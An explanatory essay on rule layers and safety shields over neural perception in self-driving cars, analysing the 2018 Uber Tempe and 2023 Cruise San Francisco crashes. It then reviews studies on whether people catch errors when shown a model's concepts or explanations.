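A car can't always obey every rule, so engineers may rank the rules in a rulebook. Suppose "don't hit a person" ranks above "don't cross a solid line". If one path would hit a pedestrian and another would cross the line, the car takes the second path, and the trace shows that it broke the line rule to obey the pedestrian rule. If the front end doesn't report the pedestrian, the first path appears to break no rule, so the car doesn't need the ranking and the trace contains no sign of a difficult decision.

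Marra and colleagues point out that shields, which block actions that would break a safety rule, can also work during training, so a car doesn't have to learn by doing dangerous things. They add that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment, and that planning further ahead can take far more computation.

The following-distance formula could serve as a shield. Suppose a planner wants to maintain speed 38 m behind the lead car in the example. Given the lead car's correct speed, the shield would make the car brake, because 38 m is less than the required 40.4 m. If that speed were misread as 22 m/s, the shield would let the planner continue. Both decisions follow correctly from the numbers the shield receives.

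Engineers can put such a shield behind an end-to-end driving network, which turns camera images into a planned path without necessarily identifying objects. The shield needs distances and speeds, so a separate perception system must supply them. A trace from this design would show why the shield allowed a path, but not why the network proposed it. The two parts may also fail at the same time if they use the same cameras or learned from similar data.

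### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software assigned each detected object a class, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", and predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. The log records how the software classified the woman.

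| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
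| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her class changed, a rule made it discard her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. When her class stayed the same for long enough, the software followed another rule and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, but she was walking across it.

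The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for a full second, because Uber's engineers worried about violent braking after false alarms and expected the human operator to take over. By then, the car could no longer avoid her without exceeding its braking limit of 7 m/s². It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

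#### What the log explained

The NTSB could trace much of this sequence to particular rules, four of which Uber later changed. The revised software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, no longer delayed emergency braking, and braked hard even when this would reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. An investigator with only images and steering commands would have had much more trouble finding these faults.

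Calculations from the log also show that moderate braking would have stopped the car in time if, at 3.9 seconds, the software had used the correct symbol, a person walking into the car's path. The car was then travelling at about 20 m/s and was about 74 m from the point of impact. With the response time and braking in the RSS example, it needed about 65 m to stop.

The log doesn't show why the lidar data led the software to choose the labels "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". The NTSB attributes both the missing pedestrian classification and the wrong predicted path to a design that didn't consider pedestrians away from crosswalks. Elsewhere it states that the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but didn't assign them the goal of crossing. This explains the wrong path better than the wrong classification. On classification itself, the NTSB remarks that identifying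 objects is hard for any automated driving system.

Later simulations don't settle the question either. Uber reported that its software from September 2018 would have recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. This is evidence that the new software could handle the scene, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside the old software. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors. A physical test with a dummy and a bicycle gave more direct evidence for the factory system, since the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

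### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. The Cruise car made the decisive error later, when it classified its own collision with her as a side impact. Its rules for a side impact were to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

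Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The rule may be sensible when another car scrapes the side of a vehicle in traffic. Here, because the car had misclassified the collision, following the rule caused a second, avoidable injury.

RSS forbids a stopped car from starting while it is dangerously close to another road user. That rule would have applied here, but it would have kept the car still only if its perception system had detected a person there.

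As in Tempe, the records let investigators connect a wrong symbol to a harmful action. But knowing that the car misjudged the point of contact doesn't explain why its software did so. Koopman (2024), who analysed the accident from the published reports, notes that the technical analysis is redacted. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far Exponent got in explaining the error.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the collision-detection subsystem could order a car to pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October accident. Developers can make that kind of correction without fully understanding a perception error, for example by having the car stay put whenever it can't rule out a person underneath. But they first have to think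 of the situation, and the original developers had not provided adequately for a person lying on the ground after a collision.

### Rules that allow for doubtful perception

Uber's one-second delay was a rule for coping with unreliable perception. It reduced false alarms but also delayed the car's response to a real emergency. More recent work tries to handle uncertainty with less drastic rules.

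Many systems use a cut-off to turn a probability into a definite object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses 0.75 and reports that values from 0.70 to 0.80 are common. At 0.75, a drop in confidence from 0.76 to 0.74 removes a pedestrian from the objects that the rules consider. The paper warns that a sudden drop could make a car stop braking too early. It therefore examines whether perception reaches stable confidence while the car still has enough distance to stop, which a high score in a single image wouldn't establish.

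Another approach increases the safety distance when conditions are poor. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to adapt safety limits to the surroundings. It adds this margin to the RSS distance:

margin = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here, o is how well the car can observe the road ahead, from 0 to 1, and v is its speed. Developers choose d₀, τ and α, with α above 0 and at most 1. Suppose d₀ is 2 m, τ is 0.5 s, the speed is 20 m/s and o is 0.75. The margin is 12 × 0.25 = 3 m if α is 1, and 6 m if α is 0.5. Only the 6 m margin would cover the 5 m shortfall from misreading the lead car's speed as 22 m/s. When visibility is perfect (o is 1), the margin is zero, so there is no extra room for a mistake about the lead car.

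*VLM-CASE* also adjusts the car's assumed braking to the road surface. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 m/s² and everything else in the example stays the same, the required gap grows from 40.4 m to 58.8 m. This adjustment makes the rule more realistic, but the surface condition is now another perception output that somebody has to check. If the model misclassifies the slippery road as dry, the car will follow about 18 m too closely, and the calculation will still look correct.

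The drawback of extra caution is more braking. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) trained simulated driving agents with and without disturbed perception. Outside the safe scenario, the measure of braking was at least three to five times as high for agents trained with disturbed perception as for those trained with correct perception. Neither group received information about how uncertain its perception was, so the agents couldn't be cautious only when they needed to be.

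*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explicitly separates rules from perception. It assumes that the safety checks, and the components that decide between braking commands, work exactly as specified because they are simple, but it treats perception errors as random quantities. For example, developers might require the car to detect an object at a certain distance, then measure by how much it falls short. A pass-or-fail test would treat a detection 1 m too late the same as one 40 m too late, which the paper considers too conservative. These measurements let engineers estimate how often the rules will receive bad inputs, but a passenger can't use that estimate to tell whether the current input is bad.

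### Does a rule layer make responsibility clear?

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if they did not respond as the rules require. In Tempe, the woman was already on the road when the car first detected her, about 107 m away. When pedestrians enter the road at a safe distance, RSS requires cars to let them pass, even if the pedestrians don't have priority. The car needed about 65 m to stop under the figures used here, so it should have braked.

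That verdict depends on where she really was. According to the car's symbols, nothing was in its path until 1.5 seconds before the impact, so in a check that used only those symbols, there would have been no reason to brake earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list sensing mistakes, along with hardware and software failures, as ways an automated car can still cause an accident and be to blame for it. A company that adopted RSS therefore could not excuse a crash by showing that its car had followed the rules using wrong information.

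The RSS definition of responsibility is less useful when several people and organisations contributed to a crash. The NTSB, which does not assign legal liability, gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It also named Uber's poor risk management, the pedestrian's crossing, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. RSS compares the conduct of road users, so it can't divide responsibility between an operator and her employer. The trace can help with part of this problem because it separates faults in Uber's rules from errors in the car's perception.

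Even among road users, knowing whether someone followed the rules doesn't settle whether they caused an accident. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS doesn't model responsibility in the philosophical sense and so can't assign it for past events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. In one of their examples, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it, which couldn't see the obstacle, crashes. The second car did nothing wrong under the rules, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the first car, which broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, can be blamed.

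Clear records also help only the people who receive them. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed in California, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention it in those meetings. They meant to let a video show it, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

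A rule layer therefore supports only a limited claim about responsibility. It specifies in advance what a car should do in a given situation, and the trace shows whether the car did that in the situation it recorded. To check whether the recorded situation matched what was on the road, investigators need evidence that doesn't come from the same symbols. In Tempe, they compared the log with video from separate cameras and returned to the road at night. They found that the street lights lit the crossing well enough for an attentive driver to see someone there.

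## Do people catch more errors when they can see the symbols?

The investigators in Tempe had video, sensor logs and plenty of time, and they already knew that something had gone wrong. But someone who works with a hybrid system every day has to notice a wrong symbol before acting on it. Advocates expect visible concepts to help, because a person can correct a wrong one and let the system recompute its output. Researchers call this correction an intervention and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models.

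### Corrections from the answer key

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on knee x-rays. Replacing two of the ten concepts with the correct labels reduced the error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a four-level scale. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of concepts, such as all those about wing colour, before it improved much.

The x-ray test corrected the same concepts in the same order for every patient, and the bird test picked groups of concepts at random, so nobody had to find the mistakes. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same features. They add that careful human studies are needed to show whether a radiologist working with the model does better than either alone.

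Correcting a model's concepts can even make its output worse. In one version of the x-ray model, training gave much more weight to the grade than to the concepts. Replacing its concepts with the true values slightly increased its error, probably because the final layer had adapted to concepts that no longer matched their names. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) also notes that the final layer can make a wrong prediction from correct concepts. Its method stores people's corrections and reuses them on similar inputs, which saves effort but could also spread a mistaken correction.

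Which concepts a person corrects greatly affects how much error remains. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that, for the same number of corrections, a well-informed choice of concepts can leave less than a tenth of the error that the usual choice leaves. A busy radiologist would therefore benefit from a system that suggests which concepts to check.

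In recent papers, the corrections still come from the labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces predicted concepts with the true ones, as Koh and colleagues did. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) increases the score of every concept labeled as present. This raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. It corrected 60.7% of the model's errors but made 9.9% of its correct predictions wrong.

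*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies images from a text description. The paper's "human intervention" adds a concept that ranks highest for the correct class to the description. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. But a person would need to know the correct class to make this correction, so they wouldn't need the model's prediction.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

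In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. Participants could correct the model's concepts. Seven did so, making a total of 93 changes, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who changed concepts diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

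In a second study, 104 people, mostly students and university staff, played Blackjack while a model read the cards and recommended moves. Half the participants had an accurate model, and the rest had one that the researchers had made less accurate by training it on aces and sevens with a different design. The table shows the percentage of correct moves in the groups that saw no additional highlighting of the image.

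| What participants saw and did | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the recommended move | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Also saw the concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Could change the concepts, but didn't | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Could change the concepts, and did | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Changing them made no significant difference overall, although people with the inaccurate model did better if they changed concepts. This would make sense if corrections help only when the model makes mistakes. But the groups were small, and participants chose whether to make changes, so those who did may have been the more careful players.

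People often improved the concepts without improving the model's output. In the dermatology study, their changes maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't get better. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted concepts differently than people would. A person who corrects an obvious mistake may therefore see no effect, or an unexpected one.

### How many wrong concepts do people change?

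*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two much larger experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant classified ten items and received no feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten and displayed six concepts for each item. The table shows how often participants were right.

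| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts added only two to four points to the benefit of seeing the model's answer, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign that concepts help people catch errors comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw only its answer got 55% of these right, while people who also saw fixed concepts got 68% right (p = 0.047).

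Some of the displayed concepts were wrong, so the experiments also show how often people acted on such mistakes.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

People clearly changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones, but they left at least two-thirds of the wrong ones unchanged. Much of this was because a third of participants never changed anything. If those participants saw about as many wrong concepts as everyone else, the others changed roughly half of the wrong sparrow concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

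Even a low rate of unnecessary changes can do harm, because most concepts are already correct. Suppose a front end gets 900 of 1,000 concepts right, and people change them at the rates in the sparrow experiment. They would fix 33 of the 100 wrong concepts but spoil 45 of the correct ones, leaving 112 wrong. At these rates, changes reduce errors overall only if more than about 13% of the concepts were wrong at the start. With the email rates, the threshold is about 29%. This calculation assumes every change was meant as a correction, but some participants may have been testing how the model would respond.

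Participants were right about sparrows more often when they changed a concept (88%) than when they didn't (79%), but for emails the rates were about the same (82% and 83%). This may be because a striped chest is easier to verify than an attempt to create time pressure. The people who changed sparrow concepts may also have been more motivated, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole result, because leaving out inactive participants didn't improve the email scores.

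### An apartment with three bathrooms

Visible reasoning can also make people less likely to correct a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's predictions. In the first three experiments, some participants had a two-feature model and others an eight-feature one. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models made the same predictions for nearly all of them.

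In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were significantly better at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's weights, including the one that caused this error, stayed closer to the prediction than people who didn't see them.

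| Experiment | People | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Less correction (0.19 standard deviations) |
| Prices scaled to the US average | 750 | Less correction (0.34) |
| People estimate every price before seeing the model | 1,000 | No significant difference |
| No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | Less correction (0.35 to 0.37) |
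| A warning about unusual apartments | 403 | No significant difference |

The last two rows cover the two halves of one experiment. The effect sizes in brackets, calculated from the reported test statistics, are small to moderate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. The results with the warning support this, since the warning told people what was unusual about the apartment. The fourth experiment counts against another explanation, that people who could guess the model's high prediction then stuck to that guess. Nobody in that experiment was asked to guess the prediction, but the weights still reduced corrections when there was no warning.

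The researchers themselves benefited from reading the model's weights, which showed them that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used this to design the apartment that misled participants. Readable rules may therefore help a developer who is searching for cases where a rule will fail, even if they distract a user who has to judge one case after another.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to treat prediction and error detection as the same skill. Its method finds visual concepts in an already trained image classifier. In a study, 465 people studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output on new images. They did significantly better with this method than with two older ones in two of three tasks. Someone who understands that a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image can predict its mistakes, but the study didn't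 test whether people overruled those mistakes.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). An explanation that makes people accept both correct and wrong advice more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in an experiment that recruited 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people did each version of each task.

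Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for the chosen answer to a logic question. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them.

These averages combine opposite effects. Explanations for the AI's chosen answer often helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

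Doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person can find the right one. In the same study, highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure made people agree with its uncertain answers less often, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave a similar result with explanations in ordinary language. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

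Neither the apartment experiments nor those by Bansal and colleagues tested a full hybrid system. The apartment model had no neural front end, and its inputs were reliable facts. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the highlighted words approximated a neural network's reasons from outside the network, and experts wrote the arguments for the logic questions. The studies of concept bottleneck models come closer, since their participants saw concepts that a front end had got wrong. But they didn't give people a faulty logical rule to find, and only the Blackjack study deliberately compared a more accurate front end with a less accurate one.

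### When is a false symbol easier to catch?

Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty street, and the trace wrongly lists "red light, 0.9". The familiar name can make the mistake more believable, because a red light is a good reason to stop. But it also gives the reader a specific claim to check against the photograph, which "stop" alone would not. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the reader can see, what they know and how much time they have.

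**Access to the raw input.** A reader who sees only the trace can't tell that the street had no traffic light, but one who also has the photograph can check in a moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier findings that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting, and that clickable sources discourage people from accepting wrong suggestions. A photograph with a box around the supposed red light could have the same effect.

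Highlighting can also mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which people were doubly misled when the visual and textual explanations were both wrong, but questioned the AI when the two conflicted. If the front end mistakes a pedestrian's red coat for a traffic light, it could highlight the coat and output "red light", and the highlight and the label would seem to confirm each other. A reader who sees the whole street is more likely to notice the pedestrian than one who sees only a cropped patch of red.

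Anyone can check for a traffic light, but checking for a particular kind of skin lesion takes expertise. Ordinary people barely agreed on the texture of a leaf, so they couldn't reliably correct that concept. An expert who can judge the concepts may already know the answer and so gain little from the model. Visible concepts are most likely to help in tasks like the sparrow task, where people can recognise a striped chest but don't know which species has one.

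**Time and attention.** Most symbols are correct, so checking each one usually seems pointless, especially when the output looks right. Asking people for their own judgement before they see the system's could help, as it may have in the third apartment experiment. A reviewer of the dashcam system could first note what is in the street, then compare those notes with the trace. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that efforts to reduce over-reliance often make systems less convenient and less pleasant to use.

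Someone who has to take over a moving car within a second or two cannot make such checks. But a developer who reviews recordings the next day can compare each concept with the video, including on drives where the car drove correctly.
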